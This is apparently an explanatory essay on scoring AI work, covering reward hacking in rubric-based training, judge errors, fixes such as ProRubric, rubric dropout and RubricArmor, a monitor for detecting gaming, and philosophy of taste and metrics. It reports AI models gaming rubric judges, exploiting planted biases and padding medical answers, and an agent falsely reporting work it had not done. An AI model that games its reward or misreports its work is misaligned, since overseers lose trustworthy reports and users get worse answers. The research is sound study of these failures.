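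A feature list helps keep agents from stopping early, because 140 open items show that the project is unfinished. It does less to prevent false ticks if the agent that builds a feature also ticks it off, as with the agent that reported a component library it had not built. Some agents stopped early for a different reason. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too soon as it neared the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic dealt with this by restarting the agent with a fresh context rather than changing the list.

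### The rubric as a training reward

A rubric gives each criterion a weight so that important ones can count for more, and a separate judge decides which criteria a piece of work meets. Developers train models on rubric scores mainly in fields such as medicine, where no test suite can check whether an answer is good.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual formula. Each question has its own rubric. A criterion has a positive weight *w* if it describes something the answer should do and a negative weight if it describes something the answer should avoid. An AI judge returns *g* = 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and *g* = 0 if it does not. The reward is

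R = (sum of w·g over criteria with w > 0 + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over criteria with w < 0) / (sum of |w| over all criteria).

An answer that does everything it should and nothing it should avoid earns 1.

Suppose the developer wants a help page on cancelling a booking and scores drafts against ten criteria with weights of equal size. Nine are for topics the page should cover, such as the deadline for a full refund and what happens to a breakfast the guest has already paid for. The tenth, "gets the hotel's policy wrong", has a weight of −1, and a page earns a point by avoiding the error. A short, correct page that covers five of the nine topics scores (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. A padded page that covers all nine but gives the wrong deadline scores (9 + 0)/10 = 0.9, even though a guest who trusts it could lose the price of a room.

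Changing the weights can reverse the result. The short page wins if an error weighs more than four times as much as a topic, and at five times it leads 0.71 to 0.64. But if the developer then adds two topics that only the padded page covers, that page leads again. The judge also answers only yes or no, so a page with six mistakes scores no worse than a page with one.

### When the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet

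The judge in this example applied the rubric correctly. Training requires so many verdicts that developers often use a cheap judge, which makes more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effects of training a model against such a judge.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions. The judge that graded its answers against rubrics was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

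Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members said the model had not met. With the weaker judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine with the weaker judge.

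The researchers sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer covered only some. In 35%, the judge accepted something that the answer only implied, or stated without the required explanation. In the rest, the judge accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria might therefore help with either judge.

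Scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, suggest that the answers themselves got worse. When the model was trained with the weaker judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. When it was trained with the stronger judge, it finished at 0.316.

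A panel of three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also devised a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the check compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as long as the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could use the point where they are closest to decide when to stop training.

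### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but it cannot apply a criterion that nobody wrote. To isolate this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the one they had trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

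The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics. All three found that completeness had improved but overall quality had declined.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
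| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics resembled the one for the help page. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone.

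During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims, and therefore more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was no higher.

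This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not retrain the model with more weight on avoiding errors, so they cannot show that the imbalance caused the decline. They ran each configuration once and tested the larger models only with the weaker judge. In science, training with the stronger judge lowered overall quality by only 0.31 points.

The reference was also a panel of AI models. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members were therefore only a few points closer to the experts than GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, at least on answers that didn't come from a model trained to score well with it.

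Even when judging without rubrics, the panel was instructed to score a response that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This tilted the overall comparison towards the original model, though it does not explain the lower relevance ratings as easily.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) confirms the decline with different models and judges but argues that much of it has a different cause, the adding up of criteria into one score. When criteria are summed, an answer can miss the one thing that matters and make up the points elsewhere. After ordinary rubric training, a small model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in text.

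The researchers saw this incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group's weight counts only if all of its criteria are met. For the help page, the developer could put the error criterion in a group with the five topics that the short page covers, with a weight of 6, and put the other four topics in a second group with a weight of 4. The short page still scores 0.6, but the padded page now scores 0.4, because its mistake makes it fail the larger group. The scores depend on the grouping. If the error criterion goes with the other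 four topics instead, both pages score 0.5.

Grouping also changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Suppose a model meets each of the other five criteria in the larger group half the time, independently of the rest. It then meets all five about 3% of the time, so meeting the sixth adds only 0.02 to the reward on average, compared with 0.1 in a plain sum. If it meets each of the five 95% of the time, meeting the sixth adds 0.46. A model therefore gains more by completing a group than by meeting easy criteria in several groups.

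ProRubric also attaches a failure clause to each group, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that cancels the group's credit. In the FrontierCode benchmark, a single fault that would block a merge brings the whole score to zero.

The table shows the main results for Qwen3-4B in medicine. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that was not used in training. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores.

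| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge with the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

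Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while new weights and shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that summing the points caused some of the loss. The remaining two-thirds may have occurred because rubrics omit important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues proposed. The two explanations are compatible, because an omission does more damage when extra content can always earn more points.

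ProRubric left appropriateness well below the untrained model's level. The researchers call this a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the specific requirements. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because points still add up across groups. Two AI judges that compared the answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model.

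A simpler method, training the model without a reward to imitate example answers, did better on the medical measures. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lowered scores more on other measures, including a 12-point drop on a science benchmark for the larger model.

With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers could not say why.

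### Omitting criteria at random

Another fix keeps the rubric and the summed score but changes which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random portion of the criteria from the reward at every training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A model can learn to satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. With dropout, that trick raises the reward only on the steps when the criterion counts.

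Dropout adds noise but does not change which answer the rubric favours on average. If the developer removes five of her ten criteria at random, the padded help page still leads by 0.3 on average. The noise is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition about why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then measured quality on outside benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

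| Benchmark | No dropout, best | No dropout, late average | 50% dropout, best | 50% dropout, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout and 21.5 points without it. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak, near step 200, would have a better model than one who used dropout and kept training. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who cannot tell when the peak has passed.

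Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, but removing 60% gave slightly worse results than removing none. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most. This lowered the late average in medicine to 27.0, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method, because removing each criterion at random 50% of the time removes both copies only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes criteria with similar wording from the reward together, so both are gone half the time. Its reported gains over ordinary dropout range from 0.8 to 2.8 points.

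Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. In the one exception, the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medicine twice with ordinary 50% dropout and twice with Block Dropout. The late averages with ordinary dropout were 26.2 and 23.1, while the model scored 23.2 without dropout. Block Dropout trailed ordinary dropout by 1.1 points in the earlier pair of runs and beat it by 2.8 in the later pair, and the researchers reported the 2.8-point difference as the gain. Gains of one to three points in medicine may therefore be due to chance, though the seven-point gain in science is harder to explain that way.

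### Planting a bias to find when gaming starts

Judges also have preferences that appear in no rubric, such as a liking for answers that praise themselves. Because nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance, it is hard to tell when a model has begun to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

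reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5·b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it does not. The features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. CHERRL records the two parts separately. The researchers dated the start of gaming to the step when two signals had both passed set thresholds: the average bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

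Gaming appeared in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset. On medical questions, a small model began to exploit the bias toward blessings at about step 68, the bias toward favoured words at step 91 and the bias toward self-praise at step 460. Exploitation began earlier for features that already tended to accompany good answers. A likely reason is that rewarding good answers also reinforced the features that came with them. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

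The researchers then built an agent that searches training logs for the start of gaming without access to the separate scores. Its best version detected gaming in all six runs. Its estimate of when gaming began was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where gaming had developed gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed gaming in three of the six runs.

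One planted bias was gamed in each of those runs, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Ordinary judges have many overlapping biases, which should make detection harder. The agent also doesn't change the reward, so somebody still has to correct the judge or the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

It is better to find a gap in a rubric before a model has trained on it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding and fixing gaps in rubrics that AI models write. One AI agent tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing agent approves the change. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

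One of the researchers' example rubrics checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds the missing check. For the help page, an attack might produce a draft that covers all nine topics correctly but puts the refund deadline after 2,000 words about parking. The developer would then know to add a criterion for where the deadline appears.

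The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking agent only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

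The researchers also trained three small models with the different rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or formatting. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less gaming. The method can repair only gaps that the attacking agent finds and the judging model recognises. The researchers also warn that the judge's mistakes can enter the revised rubric.

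### Rubrics or a single overall score

Given these problems, a developer might prefer to ask the judge for one overall score, but the usual objection is that people can't see what such a score rewards. Earlier work cited in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that judges who give only an overall score tend to favour long answers and a polished style. A rubric can have the same effect, but its owner can find the criteria responsible and change them. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort the judge's mistakes into types only because the judge had given a verdict on each criterion. Rubrics also let a physician specify what an answer about a feverish baby must include, whereas a general request for quality leaves that to the judge.

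Training on rubrics can also produce real gains. With the stronger judge, the medical model's score rose by almost half on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians had written independently of the training.

The strongest evidence for using an overall score comes from medicine, where it matched ProRubric. But the judge had the whole checklist when it gave that score, so the result supports combining the criteria differently, not dropping them. In science, where many criteria required an actual derivation, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of the lost appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

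Judgements made without a rubric are most useful for checking the rubric. In the medical experiment, they revealed a decline that the rubric score did not show, because the model had not trained on them. The developer could use the ten criteria to find what her draft help page lacks, then ask someone who has never seen the criteria whether they can tell from the draft when to cancel.

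## Why taste and product judgement resist a number

Someone who reads the help page without having seen the criteria has to rely on taste, the ability to tell better work from worse when no stated rule settles the matter. The developer needs a related ability, product judgement, to decide what the booking site should do for its users and what it should leave out. It is much harder to find a number that reliably rises and falls with the quality of the work than to rate a page 7 out of 10. The developer needs such a number if an agent is to work towards it for weeks.

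### Why no list of features guarantees elegance

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley gave the classic argument that taste does not follow rules. He compared words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "balanced" with words such as "curved" and "pale blue", which describe features that anyone with normal eyesight can point out. By taste he meant an ability to notice things, not personal liking, and he thought people used it on furniture and gardens as well as on art.

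Sibley argued that no description of a vase can guarantee that it is delicate. A vase can be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, and still not be delicate. By contrast, anything with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" is a looser term, but playing chess well can only count towards a person's intelligence, never against it, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent.

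Sibley's best evidence is that very different qualities can share the same features. Delicate things are typically pale, slim and free of sharp contrasts, but so are insipid things. A booking page with wide margins, few words and a single button may be elegant or merely empty, and a checklist of those features would give it the same score either way. Sibley thought more precise vocabulary would not help, because the exact shade that makes one painting delicate can spoil another.

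Sibley did accept that some features can rule out an aesthetic quality. A painting of only pale blue and grey bars, for example, cannot be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later article, objects that Sibley's description of such conditions as governing aesthetic terms "negatively" is confusing, but it agrees that no set of descriptive properties is sufficient for an aesthetic quality. Checklists therefore still have a limited use. A developer can reject any page whose text is too pale to read without claiming that the pages she keeps are good.

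Sibley also admitted some exceptions, though he considered them marginal. Thinner glass is usually more delicate, and a sufficiently gruesome description of a face may leave no doubt that it is ugly. The philosopher Helen Knight had argued that "piquant" has criteria, such as a turned-up nose and a pointed chin, but Sibley denied this.

The more serious objection for measurement is that a number can be useful without guaranteeing anything. Sibley imagined a man without taste who works out rules from careful observation and often says the right thing. A developer might be glad to have rules that were right nine times out of ten. But Sibley added that a slight change to an object could ruin the man's calculations, and an AI agent trying to satisfy the rules makes thousands of such changes.

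### Parts that work alone and fail together

Sibley's remark about the shade of colour also applies to the parts of a product. Suppose that 50 of every 100 guests who start a booking finish it. Putting either a running price total or a larger calendar at the top of the screen, alone, raises the number to 53. With both, only 48 finish, rather than the 56 predicted by adding the separate gains, because guests on phones have to scroll a long way to find the rooms.

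Testing the changes together would show how they affect one another, but each added change doubles the number of versions to test. Two changes require four versions of the page, one for each combination, and 20 changes require 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A small hotel doesn't have enough guests to test that many. However, most changes probably don't affect one another. Correcting a spelling mistake on the help page, for example, is an improvement whatever the calendar looks like. Somebody still has to consider the whole site to work out which changes can be judged alone.

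Because parts have to fit each other, work may also need to get worse before it gets better. A designer with excellent taste might rate the booking page 7. If the agent replaces only the calendar, she rates the page 5, because the new calendar doesn't match the old payment steps. If it replaces only the payment steps, she rates it 4. If it replaces both, she rates it 9. An agent that tries one replacement at a time and keeps only those that raise her rating will reject both, and the page will stay at 7 even though all her ratings are accurate.

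Yet the rating could also fall from 7 to 5 because the new design is bad, and people can defend almost any failing project by promising that it will improve later. The developer could leave the old page in use, let the agent finish both replacements in a copy, and compare the finished versions. She would still have to decide how long to wait, and the halfway rating would not help her.

### Quality that people recognise but cannot describe

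Asking the designer to write down what she looks for may not work either. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and observed that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot explain how.

Polanyi considered an objection from police work. A witness who cannot describe a suspect can often assemble a good likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which suggests that people can express such knowledge if they have the right tools. He answered that the witness knew the face before the tools existed, and that the witness still has to match the pictures to a memory and cannot say how.

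A designer may likewise see at once that a page feels cramped but find out only after several attempts that the line spacing was the cause. If she had written a criterion straight away, it might have been "use wider margins", and the agent would have followed a wrong rule even though her judgement was correct. Sibley noted that critics often succeed instead by pointing to particular features until other people see the quality for themselves.

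Tacit knowledge is a stronger argument against written criteria than against numbers in general, because software can learn from examples without a written rule. Face recognition software already does this, and a model might learn a designer's preferences in the same way. But people can check a face match against the identity of the person in the photograph, while they can check a model's score for a page's elegance only against more human judgements.

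### Criteria that change during grading

Those judgements can change as people make them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals try a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. All nine used language models in their work. The supplied task had the model extract the names of things from 100 tweets. Participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

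The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was unsure how to treat hashtags.

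Drift in the grading criteria makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose graders first require outputs to contain only proper nouns, then decide to accept those that contain mostly proper nouns. If 60 outputs out of 100 meet the first criterion and another 25 meet only the second, the model's score rises from 60% to 85% although the outputs are the same. The graders may have come to understand the task better, or they may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. A team can make the scores comparable by regrading the old outputs, but it has to do so every time the criteria change.

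Refusing to change the criteria can make scores steadier but less accurate. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't believe it was bad.

Some disagreements came from criteria the participants held but had not stated. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades.

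The study was small, and no session lasted more than 75 minutes. Criteria might settle after a few weeks, especially if people were grading work for their own product. However, the two participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria also kept refining their criteria. The RubricArmor results suggest something similar for AI graders, because written-out bad answers improved the rubrics more than descriptions of possible defects did.

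### When good judges disagree

Two capable people may want different things even after their criteria have settled. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. Judges are likely to disagree more about elegance, because they cannot settle the question by running the code.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains why disagreements about taste are awkward. A judgement of taste rests on a feeling, but the person making it also claims that others ought to agree. The entry takes this account from Immanuel Kant, who was following David Hume and other British writers.

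Hume argued in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that some people judge better than others. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste the same wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and they find an old key on a leather strap inside. According to Hume, good judges have sound sense and fine perception, have practised and made many comparisons, and are free of prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

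A common objection to Hume's account is that it is circular, because we seem to need good taste to recognise a good judge. Hume replied that whether someone has the qualities of a good judge is a question of fact. We can find out whether a designer has worked on many booking sites, or whether she is reviewing her own design, without deciding whether her taste is good. This answer is reasonable for practice and prejudice, but less convincing for fine perception, since most design disputes have no physical evidence that could show who perceived correctly.

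Hume also conceded that good judges can differ because of their temperament or the customs of their time and country, and that we then have no standard for choosing between them. Such differences are common in product work. Guests who book once a year may want one simple question at a time, while a travel agent who makes 40 bookings a day may want everything on one screen. If half the judges rate a page 9 and half rate it 1, its average is 5, the same as for a page that everyone finds mediocre, even though the first page could be excellent for travel agents. The hotel has to decide whom the site is for before the average is useful.

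The hotel could ask the people affected to choose what to measure. Ohnesorge (2025) reports in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that philosophers increasingly agree that a measure of a value-laden concept can succeed if the choices behind it match the values of those concerned, but argues that they have not justified the basic premise of this view. The approach would also be difficult in practice, because the hotel's guests and the travel agents would choose different measures.

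### Ratings have an order but no unit

Suppose all the judges do agree, and the booking page's score rose from 6 to 7 in March and from 7 to 8 in April. We can't conclude that the agent made equal progress in both months, because the judges had no unit of elegance to count. The first point might have come from moving a confusing button, and the second from rethinking the whole page.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale in his 1946 paper "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement". On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale, such as the finishing places in a race, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same amount wherever they occur. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice another. We usually have good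 reason to trust only the order of taste ratings, even though they look like measurements of length.

If only the order of the ratings matters, we can replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order. But this can change which average is higher. In the table, three judges rate two versions of a page. We then change every 8 to a 10, which keeps the order because 8 was the highest rating anyone gave.

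| Version | Ratings | Average | Average with 10 in place of 8 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| B | 4, 5, 8 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5 |

Version A has the higher average on the original scale and version B on the new one, although every judge still puts the ratings in the same order. The median, or middle rating, is higher for A on both scales. For the same reason, a chart that rises steadily from 5 to 8 over three months doesn't show that progress was steady, and nobody can use it to predict when the page will reach 9.

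Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, people should not average ratings on an ordinal scale, but he acknowledged that doing so often gives fruitful results. It is also sometimes safe. If version B had scored 7, 8 and 9 against A's three 6s, B would have stayed ahead under any renumbering that kept the order. Averaging is riskiest when the averages are close or the judges disagree, which is common late in a project, when the obvious faults are gone.

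*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* goes further than Stevens and denies that even ranking works has a rational basis. It starts from Sibley's thesis and argues that the aesthetic qualities of two works have no common measure, even when the works are very similar. This seems too strong as a guide to practice. The developer may not be able to compare the charm of one page with the clarity of another, but she can often say which of two drafts of the same help page is clearer. She doesn't need to choose a rating to make such pairwise comparisons.

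### Twenty requests, all closed

Product judgement often means refusing something somebody wants. Suppose guests ask for 20 options on the booking page, such as a choice of pillow or a field for a loyalty number. Each option saves 10 seconds for the 5% of guests who want it, but adds 1 second for every guest because there is one more thing to read and skip.

The agent adds all 20 and closes every request. Each option saves the average guest 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 seconds but adds 1 second, for a net loss of 0.5 seconds. Together, the 20 options slow the average guest by 10 seconds. Yet anyone who asked for an option would approve of it, since it saves them a net 9 seconds. If the developer checked each request with the guests who had made it, she would get 20 favourable replies.

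The average doesn't show who gains and who loses. A guest who wants *k* of the options saves 10*k* seconds and loses 20, so only guests who want at least three save time overall. If guests want each option independently of the others, about 74% lose time, 19% break even and fewer than 8% gain. If the same 5% of guests want all 20 options, each of them saves three minutes and everyone else loses 20 seconds. The average loss is 10 seconds in both cases, but in the second case the 5% might be regular customers the hotel wants to please.

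A better number would solve part of the problem. If the developer had measured the time that all guests took, she would have found the loss, and she could have calculated that an option must help more than 10% of guests to save time overall. But that rule would also reject an option that lets blind guests use the site with a screen reader, if fewer than 10% needed it. Without the option, those guests might be unable to book at all, and the hotel should not weigh that against a second of someone else's time. Even if she measures seconds, the developer still has to decide which losses are acceptable and for whom.

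### A search engine that earned more with worse results

Product metrics can improve when a product gets worse. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

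Both numbers were closely related to long-term goals that Microsoft's executives had set for Bing's share of all search queries and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise these measures. But users who got poor results had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements were now more relevant than the results beside them. The researchers point out that if the short-term numbers had been a good guide, Microsoft should have made Bing worse on purpose. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

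To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session are ambiguous, since they may rise because people are struggling to find an answer or fall because people have given up. The researchers therefore wanted this number to fall only if users still completed their tasks.

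They preferred sessions per user because they reasoned that satisfied people come back more often. In a hypothetical example, someone uses Bing for 10 sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. If poor results raise the queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the person then gets annoyed and returns only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment that counts queries might record only the increase, while the number of sessions would fall as soon as people started to stay away.

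Kohavi and colleagues wanted to count the tasks that each user brought to Bing, but they had no good way to identify a task. They recommended raising revenue without reducing measures of engagement such as sessions per user. They also had to assume that a better experience would attract more users in the long run, an effect that a controlled experiment cannot measure.

Sessions per user would be a poor measure for the hotel because a guest who needs five visits to finish a booking would score higher than one who books in a single visit and returns next summer. It suited Bing because people have new things to search for every day. Choosing it took an understanding of why people use a search engine, so the better number still depended on product judgement.

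### When people adopt the number as their own aim

In the Bing case, people who knew what a search engine was for noticed that the numbers were misleading. They might not have noticed if they had come to care mainly about queries and revenue. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this change value capture. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes how someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, often a metric, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation.

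Nguyen tells of two friends of a relative who wore step counters on a long holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but were swayed by the step count because it was clear and they had no similar measure for the rest.

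Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to find out what different schools were trying to do, and the choice often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Many schools gave up their own missions to protect their rank. Nguyen distinguishes the schools from the students, because a school could keep its values and still have to compete for applicants and donations, whereas most students seemed to care about the ranking itself.

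The same distinction applies to the token leaderboards. Amazon employees who ran pointless tasks to climb a ranking were responding to pressure, and if they knew the tasks were pointless, the ranking had not captured their values. An engineer who felt proud of the total would be a better example of value capture. Goodhart's law describes a number that stops tracking the goal, whereas in value capture the number replaces the goal, so nobody has a reason to check whether the two differ.

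People may not realise that it has happened. In what Nguyen calls application capture, they still describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about understanding and still judge each of her articles by its citations. The developer may say that she wants guests to book without trouble, but feel each morning that the night went well because the agent closed 31 items.

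Nguyen accepts some uses of metrics. Someone who wants to be healthier can count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel better, and change or drop the goal if they don't. He considers this controlled use, because the person still judges the goal by their fuller values.

Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, replied to an earlier version of the argument. Ridge accepts the warning in general but thinks that value capture can sometimes make a person's life better. His example is someone at risk of alcoholism, for whom an occasional glass of wine would be ideal. Each drink carries so little risk that having it is reasonable, but a long series of such decisions could ruin the person's life. An app that counts sober days may help them believe that they must never drink. That belief is too simple and strictly false, but they are better off with it. Ridge concludes that values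 can be inaccurate without being harmful.

Some software decisions have the same structure. If releasing the site with a failing test has a 1% chance of causing a serious breakdown, one such release may be worth the risk. After 100 independent releases like this, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 63%. A team that never releases with a failing test may do better than one that weighs every case carefully.

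Ridge's defence depends on people not reconsidering the rule whenever they are tempted to break it, while Nguyen's idea of controlled use depends on their reviewing it periodically. A team can do both by following the rule on release nights and discussing it twice a year. But Ridge's defence works best for a fixed limit on something harmful. It gives much less support to a score that people try to raise without limit, such as closed requests or an elegance rating, because the danger there is that people keep following the number after it has stopped being useful.

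## Turning judgements of taste into scores

People who build AI systems want a score for taste because an agent can produce more drafts in a night than a designer can look at in a month. They can ask people to rate each draft or choose between two, give either task to an AI model, or train a model to predict people's choices. The resulting scores contain information about quality, but less than their precision suggests.

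### Rating scales

Each rater scores one piece of work at a time, say from 1 to 10, and the result is usually the average of several raters' scores. The method takes little work, because a rater gives only 100 ratings for 100 drafts and doesn't have to compare a new draft with the old ones. But raters differ on what an 8 means. *UniCreative* (2026), which describes a way of training models for creative writing, argues that such a score stays ambiguous without a fixed reference. If a strict designer rates the old booking page 5 and a generous one rates the new page 7, the pages may be equally good.

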